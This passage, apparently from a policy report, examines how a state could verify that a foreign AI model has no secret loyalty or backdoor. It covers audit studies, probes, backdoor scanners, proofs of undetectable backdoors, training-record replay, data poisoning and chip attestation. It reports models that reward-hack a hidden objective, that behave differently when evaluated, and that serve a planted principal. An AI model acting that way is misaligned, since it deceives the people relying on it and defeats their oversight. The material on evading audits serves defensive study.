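When Petri had both the principal and the situation, the smallest model behaved loyally in 40 per cent of its audits, but the original version, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. Small models can give alarming answers to prompts about political extremism even if nobody has tampered with them. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the questioning of the 7-billion model with four other politicians in the principal's place. The model showed loyalty to the true principal in 18 per cent of answers and to the others in 4 to 8 per cent. An auditor can thus confirm a suspected loyalty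 by comparison, but only after guessing both the principal and the situation. Auditing every pairing of 100 principals and 1,000 situations twenty times would take two million audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately long list.

These results come from one narrow loyalty in three models much smaller than the systems a ministry would use. A government inspectorate could also try many more than ten prompts per technique. Petri may have failed partly because the loyalty was fragile and appeared less often in its conversations than in the prepared test conversations. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more dependable. They ran no white-box tests, which they think might do better. They had more success screening the training data, which an outsider with only the finished model can't do.

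### What a clean result proves

A tester who finds nothing can still put a limit on how common the behaviour is. The limit follows from the earlier formula for the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss a behaviour that appears in a fraction *p* of answers. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a completely clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

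(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean answers therefore bound the rate below about 10 per cent, and 3,000 bound it below about one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million would take about three million clean answers.

Even the 10 per cent figure is too optimistic for an audit like Lamerton and Roger's, because their thirty answers came from only ten prompts. If the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, repeating each one three times adds little information, and ten independent trials can show only that the rate is below about 26 per cent.

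A worse problem, which more answers cannot fix, is that the tester's prompts may not meet the activating condition. The rate *p* equals *q* × *r*, where *q* is the share of those prompts that meet the condition and *r* is how often the behaviour appears once it is met. A clean run limits only this product, but the ministry wants to know *r*. In Lamerton and Roger's models, *r* was about 0.7. Thirty clean answers are compatible with that figure as long as fewer than about one prompt in seven meets the condition. If no prompt meets it, *q* is zero, and a million clean answers are compatible with a model that serves its principal whenever the condition is met.

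The bound therefore holds only for the mixture of prompts that the tester used. A ministry could make that mixture more realistic by recording its own questions for a year and replaying them to the model. If none of 300,000 questions triggered the behaviour, the ministry could be fairly confident that it affected fewer than one in 100,000 of its ordinary questions. But the ministry would ask different questions during a blockade or a banking panic, when a hostile principal would most want help. Whoever instils a loyalty chooses the conditions that trigger it, so the tester cannot assume that those conditions are typical.

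The calculation also assumes that the tester can recognise a disloyal answer. This was easy for Lamerton and Roger, whose models encouraged violence. A regulation with one clause drafted slightly in the host's favour is much harder to recognise as disloyal, because an honest model might well have written the same clause. Kwon and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so their answers in the test are not a fair sample of their answers in use.

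### Looking inside the model

White-box audits are meant to avoid the need to guess the right question. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the scoring of its own training, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that teams succeeded only with access to the weights and the training data, and that the team that could only query the model failed. Lamerton and Roger mention that one useful tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The exercise is good evidence that access helps, but it involved only one model and four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and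 the data, it doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with less encouraging results. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight open model from the American company Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model with various tools and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any was right. The agent repeated each investigation 16 times.

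The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI to write a wide variety of opening passages, which the suspect model then continued as plain text without the chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. No tool of any kind improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models.

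One of the 14 behaviours resembled a narrow loyalty. The model gave researchers at Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped find it. The agent instead had the model write the user's side of many conversations, and the model kept producing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

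Lamerton and Roger had no success with similar techniques until they knew the principal. The results could differ because many of the AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in everyday conversation, and because the agent could try far more prompts and follow up what it found. This suggests that black-box audits can work well against behaviour that appears often, and that a narrow loyalty is close to the worst case for them.

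Sheshadri and colleagues also found a risk of false accusations. One white-box tool pushes a model's internal activity in the direction associated with honest answers. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Between rival powers, a false confession could be worse than no result. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would have suspected a model without one.

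Other white-box methods have done better on narrower tasks. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given a randomly chosen bad case and a randomly chosen innocent one, they ranked the bad case higher more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because such a probe gives its warning when the trigger arrives, it could guard a model that the ministry runs on its own servers, but during an inspection somebody would have to supply the trigger. The same paper cautions that the result may not carry over to another family of models, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

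*LoyalLens*, an unreviewed software project, claims a perfect score in detecting a loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's in a small Qwen model, even on prompts unrelated to the trigger. It requires the weights, a matched control and the name of the principal, because training it to detect one principal does not help it detect another. A rival that suspects a particular government could supply that name. If independent researchers reproduced the result on large models, it would be the most useful test so far for this purpose.

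In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for backdoors, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It doesn't require knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, because models with backdoors tend to memorise the tainted examples especially well. It then picks out phrases that recur in the fragments and tries each as a possible trigger. A phrase looks suspicious if the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt and gives unusually predictable answers when it is present. The scanner needn't recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

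The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88 per cent) whose backdoor trigger produced one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic as before, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. AI News reported that on the harder task of finding triggers that make a model write insecure code, the scanner recovered working triggers for most of the models. Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and cannot examine a model available only over the internet. The largest model in its tests had 14 billion weights. The scanner would have little to detect in a model with a broad loyalty that has no fixed trigger or response.

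An inspector could try to work backwards from a harmful action to the circumstances that would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this approach by searching a model's internal workings, assuming they already knew the action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

All these white-box methods need the weights, which currently favours American inspectors. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models, and American agencies have tested some of them. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret, so a Chinese inspector would need the developer's cooperation and probably an export licence. A neutral data centre of the kind Harack describes could let an inspector's program examine secret weights without copying them, but the tests it ran would still be ones that miss many hidden behaviours in much smaller models.

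### Backdoors that no test could find

Better tools may improve these figures, but there are theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

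Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who can only query the model has no practical way to discover this backdoor. Even given both the original model and the altered one, an investigator without the key could not find any input on which they differ. Finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result covers any model of the type they studied.

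They also proved a stronger result for certain simple networks, where even an investigator who has the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one in any reasonable time. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

The proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, whereas a language model produces text. The argument about queries still applies in principle, because it doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so a rival has good reason never to treat a black-box audit as proof. The stronger result is harder to extend, because the networks it covers are far simpler than a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models, but only if a very powerful form of cryptographic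 scrambling exists and the developer's normal procedure includes scrambling the finished model so that nobody can understand how it works. The paper calls its constructions purely theoretical, and a verifier could refuse any model that had been scrambled this way. Nobody has shown whether an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from every possible white-box audit.

A more recent result limits what an attacker can achieve by tainting data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the bad behaviour. If the model can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of these examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of examples can learn it too by repeating the training. A rule too hard for anyone to learn could not have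 entered the model through training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

This result is of limited use to the ministry because the defender needs a collection of inputs correctly marked as triggers or not, and a ministry that merely suspects a backdoor has none. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, which he distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also leaves out attackers who can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training, as a developer acting for its government could. The result is therefore more reassuring about outsiders than about the host state. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training, with random numbers that the trainer cannot control.

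### Two public accusations

In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Kwon and colleagues report in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* that xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended consequence of what the model knew about its own origins. xAI's admission is strong evidence that the behaviour occurred, but the evidence that anybody intended it is weak. A model that has learned who owns its developer might treat the owner's opinions as relevant without being instructed to, and a model deliberately trained to be loyal to him could behave the same way. Kwon and colleagues define a secret loyalty as intentional, and they cite this case only to illustrate what one could look like. To determine whether anybody intended the behaviour, an outsider would need xAI's training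 records and the instructions it gave the model.

A year later, on 8 July 2026, the Chinese industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic (Bork, 2026, *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*). It claimed that the tool secretly sent users' sensitive data, including their locations and identities, to remote servers without their consent (Quartz, 2026). The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and told users to remove them or upgrade. Anthropic replied that the function was an experiment to prevent abuse and not a backdoor (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*). It said that it had since removed the mechanism and that people in China should not have been using Claude at all (Asokan, 2026, *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported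 Security Risks in Claude Code*).

Others raised the matter before the ministry did. *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), a 30 June entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes an allegation that hidden code identified users in China, or users connecting through Chinese intermediaries, and inserted information about them into the prompts it sent. The entry is a machine-written summary and is weak evidence by itself, but in its reported replies Anthropic disputed the mechanism's purpose and not its existence. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the tool collected some information about Chinese users without telling them, though the reports do not establish exactly what it sent.

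Anthropic had a plausible commercial motive. In June it had accused Alibaba of using fake accounts to extract Claude's capabilities and train competing systems (Fortune, 2026), and a company that believed this would want to know which accounts were Chinese. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, attributes Alibaba's ban on internal use of Claude to the database's finding, but Alibaba was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the ban does not independently confirm that finding.

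None of this shows that Claude has a hidden loyalty or that the US government was involved. The disputed mechanism was in the program on the user's computer, not in the model's weights. Chinese users could still reasonably object, whatever Anthropic's motive, because American agencies can order the company to hand over data it holds. The case was also much easier to investigate than a hidden loyalty would be. Anyone who kept a copy of an affected version of the program can examine its code and watch what it sends, but only Anthropic can examine Claude's weights.

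## Checking how a model was trained

A verifier can check how the developer trained a model instead of testing the finished model. Training is a long calculation that starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step, using a new batch of data. If the developer keeps a full record, somebody else can repeat any part of the calculation and see whether the result matches the record. The verifier can also search the record for anything that would have given the model a hidden loyalty, whereas a black-box auditor has to guess which question would expose one.

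*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out the basic method. One of the researchers' reasons for developing it was that countries building AI of military importance may not believe each other's claims about it. An existing technique, proof of learning, let a company show that it had trained a model and not stolen it, but the technique only had to defeat cheats who used less computing power than the original training. Choi and colleagues wanted to catch a developer that lied about its data, even one that could use much more computing power than that.

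### Fixing the record in advance

The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the program used them, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A dishonest developer could invent a transcript afterwards, so the developer should have to commit to each part as training proceeds. It can do this with a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. The developer publishes the string, called a hash commitment, which identifies the file.

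*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a recent version of the method for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company adds a random number to the record of each step before hashing it, so that outsiders cannot confirm guesses about the contents. It links the hashes in order and seals the series. After that, a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor will check. If the company knew the choice beforehand, it could carry out those steps honestly and tamper with the others.

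A commitment stops the developer from changing its account of training, but that account could still be false. The developer could commit to a history in which training began with the finished weights. It could also choose convenient initial weights, or make up data that push the weights toward the values it wants. Choi and colleagues therefore require a random seed, fixed in advance, to determine both the initial weights and the order of the data.

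### Rerunning part of the training

To check a stretch of training, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues assumed that small variations in the hardware would prevent two runs from agreeing exactly, so their verifier accepts a small discrepancy. Call the starting weights *S*, the developer's next checkpoint *C* and the verifier's own result *R*. The stretch passes if

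‖*R* − *C*‖ ÷ ½(‖*R* − *S*‖ + ‖*C* − *S*‖) < ε

The first term measures how far apart the two results are, and the second is the average distance the weights moved during the stretch. The verifier chooses the limit ε. A higher limit allows more hardware noise but also more tampering.

Rerunning everything would be too expensive. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing so routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training. The verifier therefore takes a random sample. Suppose that training consists of 1,000 equal stretches, that the developer tampered with 10, and that the verifier reruns 100. The verifier misses the tampering only if all 10 lie among the 900 stretches it leaves alone, which has a probability of

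900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

The verifier therefore has about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. Rerunning 250 stretches raises this to about 94 per cent, but takes a quarter of the computing power of the original training.

| Stretches tampered with | Chance of catching one if the verifier reruns 100 | If it reruns 250 | If it reruns 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
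| 3 | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 10 | 65% | 94% | 99.9% |

To detect tampering, the verifier has to sample a stretch where it took place because, as Xia and colleagues point out, later steps can be correct calculations from weights that somebody has already altered. *AI Integrity* cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. So few documents could fit into a single stretch, and the verifier would have to rerun 950 of the 1,000 stretches to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

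A verifier can improve these odds by concentrating on the parts of training where tampering is most likely. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the initial training, so the verifier could rerun all of the fine-tuning. *AI Integrity* suggests that companies may vet their fine-tuning data less strictly than data from the public internet, and that an attacker mostly needs inside access to taint the fine-tuning data. Agents of the host state on the developer's staff would have that access.

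Xia and colleagues tried a method in which the company reports the model's error and the size of the change to its weights at each step, and the auditor samples more heavily where these figures jump. In two tests with an altered learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, this cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent. When the company had skipped steps without producing unusual figures, the audit took 38 per cent longer than with plain random sampling. The researchers also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

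Choi and colleagues found a test that uses less computing and that a verifier can apply to every stretch of training. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage is largest at the next checkpoint. The verifier takes a small sample of the declared data and checks whether the advantage peaks at the checkpoint right after the developer says it used that data. If many documents show no such peak, the developer probably didn't train on everything it declared. The effect appeared in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in Pythia, a family of open research models, where it was clearer in a larger model than in a smaller one. Choi and colleagues' methods can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing used in training. But the test cannot reveal documents that the developer used and left out of the transcript, because the verifier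 doesn't have their text to test. The researchers concede that any check using much less computing than full retraining will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points.

They also assume that a developer will lie only if it expects not to be caught. That may be true of a company that could lose customers, but a host government preparing for war might accept a 65 per cent chance of exposure, especially if it expected to use the loyalty before the audit ended.

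### Getting exactly the same numbers

A verifier that tolerates hardware noise may overlook a few tainted documents, because their effect on the weights may be no larger than the noise. The noise comes largely from rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and it loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Graphics chips keep more digits, but they divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The resulting small differences accumulate over a long training run.

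*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete initial training run with this noise removed. The researchers work for Gensyn, a company that develops software for reproducible training. The software performs every sum in a fixed order on all types of chip, which makes training somewhat slower. It also derives each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many machines share the work. An auditor can rerun any step on one ordinary computer and expect every digit to match. The model, Open-1B, has 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 48 graphics chips in about 28 days and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Training stopped and restarted several times, and Gensyn confirmed that the hashes from the repeated steps agreed.

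No single auditor could practically rerun all 80,957 steps on ordinary hardware, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few each. The hash of the whole run shows that Gensyn has not changed its record since publishing it. Donaghy and colleagues claim that the hash "definitively proves" that training went as declared, but this is true only to the extent that somebody has rerun the steps.

Open-1B is far smaller than the models a finance ministry would use, and its public record covers only the initial training. Xia and colleagues partly address the second limitation by exactly reproducing 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In a smaller trial of the full procedure, their auditor rejected a false report about the size of a change to the weights. Neither project covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the scores its answers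 receive. Leading developers rely heavily on this method, and the model itself generates much of the training data.

### Searching the data

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the developer used the data it declared. Xia and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope any harmful data that the developer has openly committed to. If the transcript includes ten thousand documents written to favour the host state, every stretch of training will still pass. The verifier therefore has to search the data too. No group of people could read it all, so another AI has to do most of the reading.

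Lamerton and Roger tested such a monitor on the training data for some of their secretly loyal models. They mixed tainted conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions, drew 100 at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. They then counted how many of the conversations with the top rating were tainted.

| Tainted share of the mixture | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, tainted |
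|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor did far better than chance, and better than the same researchers' black-box audits of the finished models. Each sample had two false alarms, and precision fell as tainted examples became rarer, but the numbers are so small that luck alone could explain the decline. A sample of 100 would contain on average about 12, 6 or 3 tainted conversations, so the monitor probably gave the top rating to fewer than half of the tainted ones.

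Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning set, where people can follow up every alarm, but less so for the initial training data. The monitor wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of innocent conversations. At the same rate, it would flag about seven million of the 332 million documents that Gensyn collected for Open-1B, though this is only a rough estimate because web pages differ from conversations. The monitor's task was also easy, as the auditors' was, because the tainted conversations encouraged violence.

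Automatic filters for suspicious documents face a similar difficulty. *AI Integrity* considers a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of tainted text. The 250 documents in the Anthropic experiment came to about 287,000 tokens. To get that much past the filter, an attacker would need to supply a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only about three millionths of the training data. This assumes that a much larger model is as easy to taint as the ones in the experiment.

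A rival that already suspects a particular principal could narrow the search by having a monitor examine every document that mentions the host government, the disputed border or the rival's own software. *AI Integrity* considers this targeted search more manageable than general filtering. The rival would want to use its own monitor, as with tests of the finished model.

Some tainted data contain nothing for a monitor to recognise. *AI Integrity* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the tainted examples even with information about how the attack worked and what behaviour would result. In a related effect called subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. *AI Integrity* reports no known technique for detecting either in the data. Lamerton and Roger accept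 that such methods might defeat data monitoring entirely.

Subliminal learning works only when the model that wrote the training text and the model trained on it derive from the same original, so verifiers can partly guard against it. If the developer records which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, the verifier can identify text that came from a related model and inspect that model's training as well. This could take the inspection back through several generations of models, and a developer that didn't keep records for an early model could not reconstruct them now.

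### Controls inside the company

A search of the data works better if the verifier also knows who added each document and when. This would help separate bias from loyalty, because a batch of slanted newspaper articles looks far more suspicious if an engineer inserted it by hand a week before training ended. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers record each document's web address, collection date and every later change. They should keep the data on storage that nobody can overwrite and check the hashes regularly. Ideally they would also save the full state of training at every step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage, and nobody has yet found a practical way to do it.

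*AI Integrity* also recommends that several people approve any change to the data or the filters, and any release of a new model. An independent party should confirm that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. Separate teams should build different filters, so that no single employee knows how to get past them all. This slows the work and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. Developers should occasionally plant known bad documents to see whether the filters catch them. *AI Integrity* calls for stronger programmes against insider threats, but says little about how a company should vet its employees.

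These measures would hinder a lone engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. They offer less protection against the host state, which can give orders to both of the required approvers, or to an executive who can override them. A rival state could rely on a two-person rule only if the host had no power over one of the two, such as an inspector the rival had appointed.

*AI Integrity* also recommends that teams from the US intelligence agencies test American developers' security by trying to break into their training systems, and that the results be kept secret. American officials may see this as a sensible precaution, but it might alarm a rival state. Chinese officials would see the host state's spies learning how to gain access to the model.

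### How much a developer would have to reveal

Outside evaluators today see far less than any of these checks would require. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the problem on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR studied risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, it had to connect each question to a specific risk in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove information before publication. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

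In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, proposed much greater openness as part of AI 2040, its plan for a treaty between the United States and China. It set out four possible arrangements.

| Proposal | What outsiders could see | What it would show a rival about control |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone can read nearly all the code, methods and documentation, and pay to run experiments on unfinished models. Weights and much of the training data stay inside | How the developer trained the model, except for whatever lies in the withheld data |
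| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors work inside a guarded site. The public gets reports that both sides have approved | Much the same, but only through its own auditors |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send information out | The auditors may know a great deal, but their government has to take their judgement on trust |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research takes place, and inspectors check that the computers are not doing any | That nobody is training a new model, but nothing about the models already in use |

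The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. It argues that this would almost eliminate secret loyalties, because American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training and anyone could trace those steps. Only collusion between the two governments would defeat it. But the plan forbids anyone to look directly at the withheld data, where a loyalty might be hidden, so the verifier would still need a program to search the data without disclosing them.

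The METR staff member writing in Planned Obsolescence supports the idea, but admits that it would nearly wipe out the companies' enormously valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. The writer expects governments to settle for third-party audits, which would leave more room for doubt.

Openness could also spread dangerous methods to secret projects elsewhere. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 per cent of advances in AI methods would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent from the sealed site. It stresses that the figures are very rough and that its members are not security experts. The first two figures are fairly close because researchers who go home remember what they learned. The group accepts the leaks because it fears badly informed regulation more than secret projects, and because the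 treaty would slow the discovery of new methods.

A rival concerned only about control needs to know just whether the declared data and code produced these weights and whether the data favour the host. Neither answer requires publishing the methods. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who can see everything and will keep it secret, and they leave confidentiality to later work. Xia and colleagues also give their auditor the data and weights, although they mention two systems that can prove facts about fine-tuning without disclosing either but require a lot of computing. Rerunning the chosen stretches of training in a neutral data centre of the kind Harack describes might be more practical.

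Countries that take no part in the inspection would gain less from any private arrangement than from total transparency. If a third country's finance ministry used an American model, total transparency would let its own experts study how the developer trained it. Under filtered transparency, they would have to rely on reports that the American and Chinese governments had both agreed to release.

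## Checking what runs in a rival's data centre

Suppose inspectors from the ministry's country have tested a model, rerun parts of its training and found nothing wrong. If the ministry then sends a question to a data centre in the host state, the answer does not show that the inspected model produced it. The company could have used a different model, or added a paragraph to the inspected model's system prompt telling it to favour the host in border disputes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out that everyone who uses a large model as a cloud service has this problem, because customers cannot feasibly rerun such a model themselves.

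A company could send a cryptographic proof with each answer, but according to the same paper, producing one can take hundreds of seconds for models with billions of weights. Engineers have therefore looked for evidence that is easier to produce, either from the chips or from the cables into the data centre.

### Statements signed by a chip

An attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software and model it is running. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which shields data while a chip processes it. Using attestation to check a foreign model would take five steps.

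1. The inspectors publish a hash of the weights they examined and a hash of the program that runs them.
2. When the machine starts, code built into the hardware hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next, and so on, until the last one hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The ministry's computer sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the recorded hashes together with this number, using a private key that its manufacturer placed inside it. Because the number is new, the machine can't reuse an old statement.
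5. The ministry's computer checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the hashes with the published ones. If everything matches, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine and sends its question.

Software can add to the chip's record of hashes but cannot overwrite it. If the record holds the value *R* and the next file is *F*, the new value is

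*R*′ = *H*(*R*, *H*(*F*))

where *H* is the hash function. The final value depends on every file and on the order in which the machine loaded them, and a dishonest program has no practical way to restore an earlier value.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using attestation to show that the model in service is the one that evaluators tested. This would reveal a substituted model, but it might not reveal secret instructions. An operator normally sends the system prompt as ordinary text with each request, so the attestation covers the program that accepts the prompt but not the prompt itself. Inspectors could insist on a program that rejects any system prompt whose hash they have not published. They would need similar rules for the filters that screen questions, the documents the model looks up, and any small files of extra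 weights that change its behaviour.

An update to anything the chip measures changes a hash, so the ministry's computer would detect it immediately and could refuse to continue. But the company replaces its model every few months and may revise the prompt and filters much more often. Each time, the ministry would have to wait for a new inspection or accept a version that nobody had checked. If the update fixed an urgent security hole, waiting could be more dangerous than accepting it unchecked.

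A matching hash also does not rule out a loyalty that was already in the weights when the inspectors examined them. It covers only the machine that signed the statement, so the company could run an altered copy on another machine.

### Who holds the signing key

An attestation is useful only to a verifier who trusts the manufacturer's key, which engineers call the root of trust. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which make many of the processors in American AI data centres, are subject to American law. If a US agency persuaded or compelled one of them to certify a key that belonged to no real chip, a computer holding that key could sign any statement the agency wanted. A Chinese verifier would see a valid signature from the right company. It isn't clear that American law would allow such an order, but the verifier could not tell whether an agency had given one.

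American officials would have the same objection to a Chinese model running on Huawei's chips. If the Chinese developer used American chips, the officials might trust the manufacturer, but the chips would be in China, where the developer's engineers could take them apart.

In 2025 several academic teams showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can recover secrets that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing is supposed to protect. They did this by connecting cheap home-made devices to the wiring between the server's processor and its memory. In some cases the secrets included the keys that sign attestations, so the researchers could forge statements that passed the official checks. One team also used stolen keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to withstand such physical attacks.

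That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company, since the cloud company has guards and little reason to steal from its customers. But when one state checks another's AI, the state being checked owns the building and employs the guards. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and Harack has the same doubt about confidential computing. A finance ministry might still accept confidential computing for tax appeals, where it would at least make cheating harder for a company acting alone.

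### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025 China's government publicly accused Nvidia, an American chip maker, of hiding controls in its products. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of its H20 AI chip, CTV News reported, and told it to submit relevant documents (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits, and the Trump administration had lifted a block on its sale about two weeks earlier. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting them down.

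Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial a few days later in the company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post, which was aimed partly at American politicians, also argued that nobody should add such features. Reber had been a cybersecurity official in the US government, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), so his denial might not have reassured Chinese readers.

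Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, one lawmaker had proposed requiring AI chips to verify their own location and preventing some from starting up, to stop smuggling into China. Nvidia objected that such hardware would create security holes and undermine trust in American products. It preferred software features that the user controls.

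The public statements do not settle whether the H20 had a hidden control. The regulator relied on what others had said, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to steer companies towards Chinese chips. Nvidia had a large market to lose, and no customer could fully check its denial because the chip has tens of billions of transistors. The American proposals are weak evidence that the chips already had these functions, since lawmakers might call for a feature because it was missing. The proposals do show that some people in the host state wanted it to control chips abroad, so China's worry about future chips was reasonable even if the accusation about the H20 was false.

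Verification researchers want location checks too, for a different purpose. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send signed messages to a chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the message has to travel both ways. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is again the private key, since anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer somewhere else.

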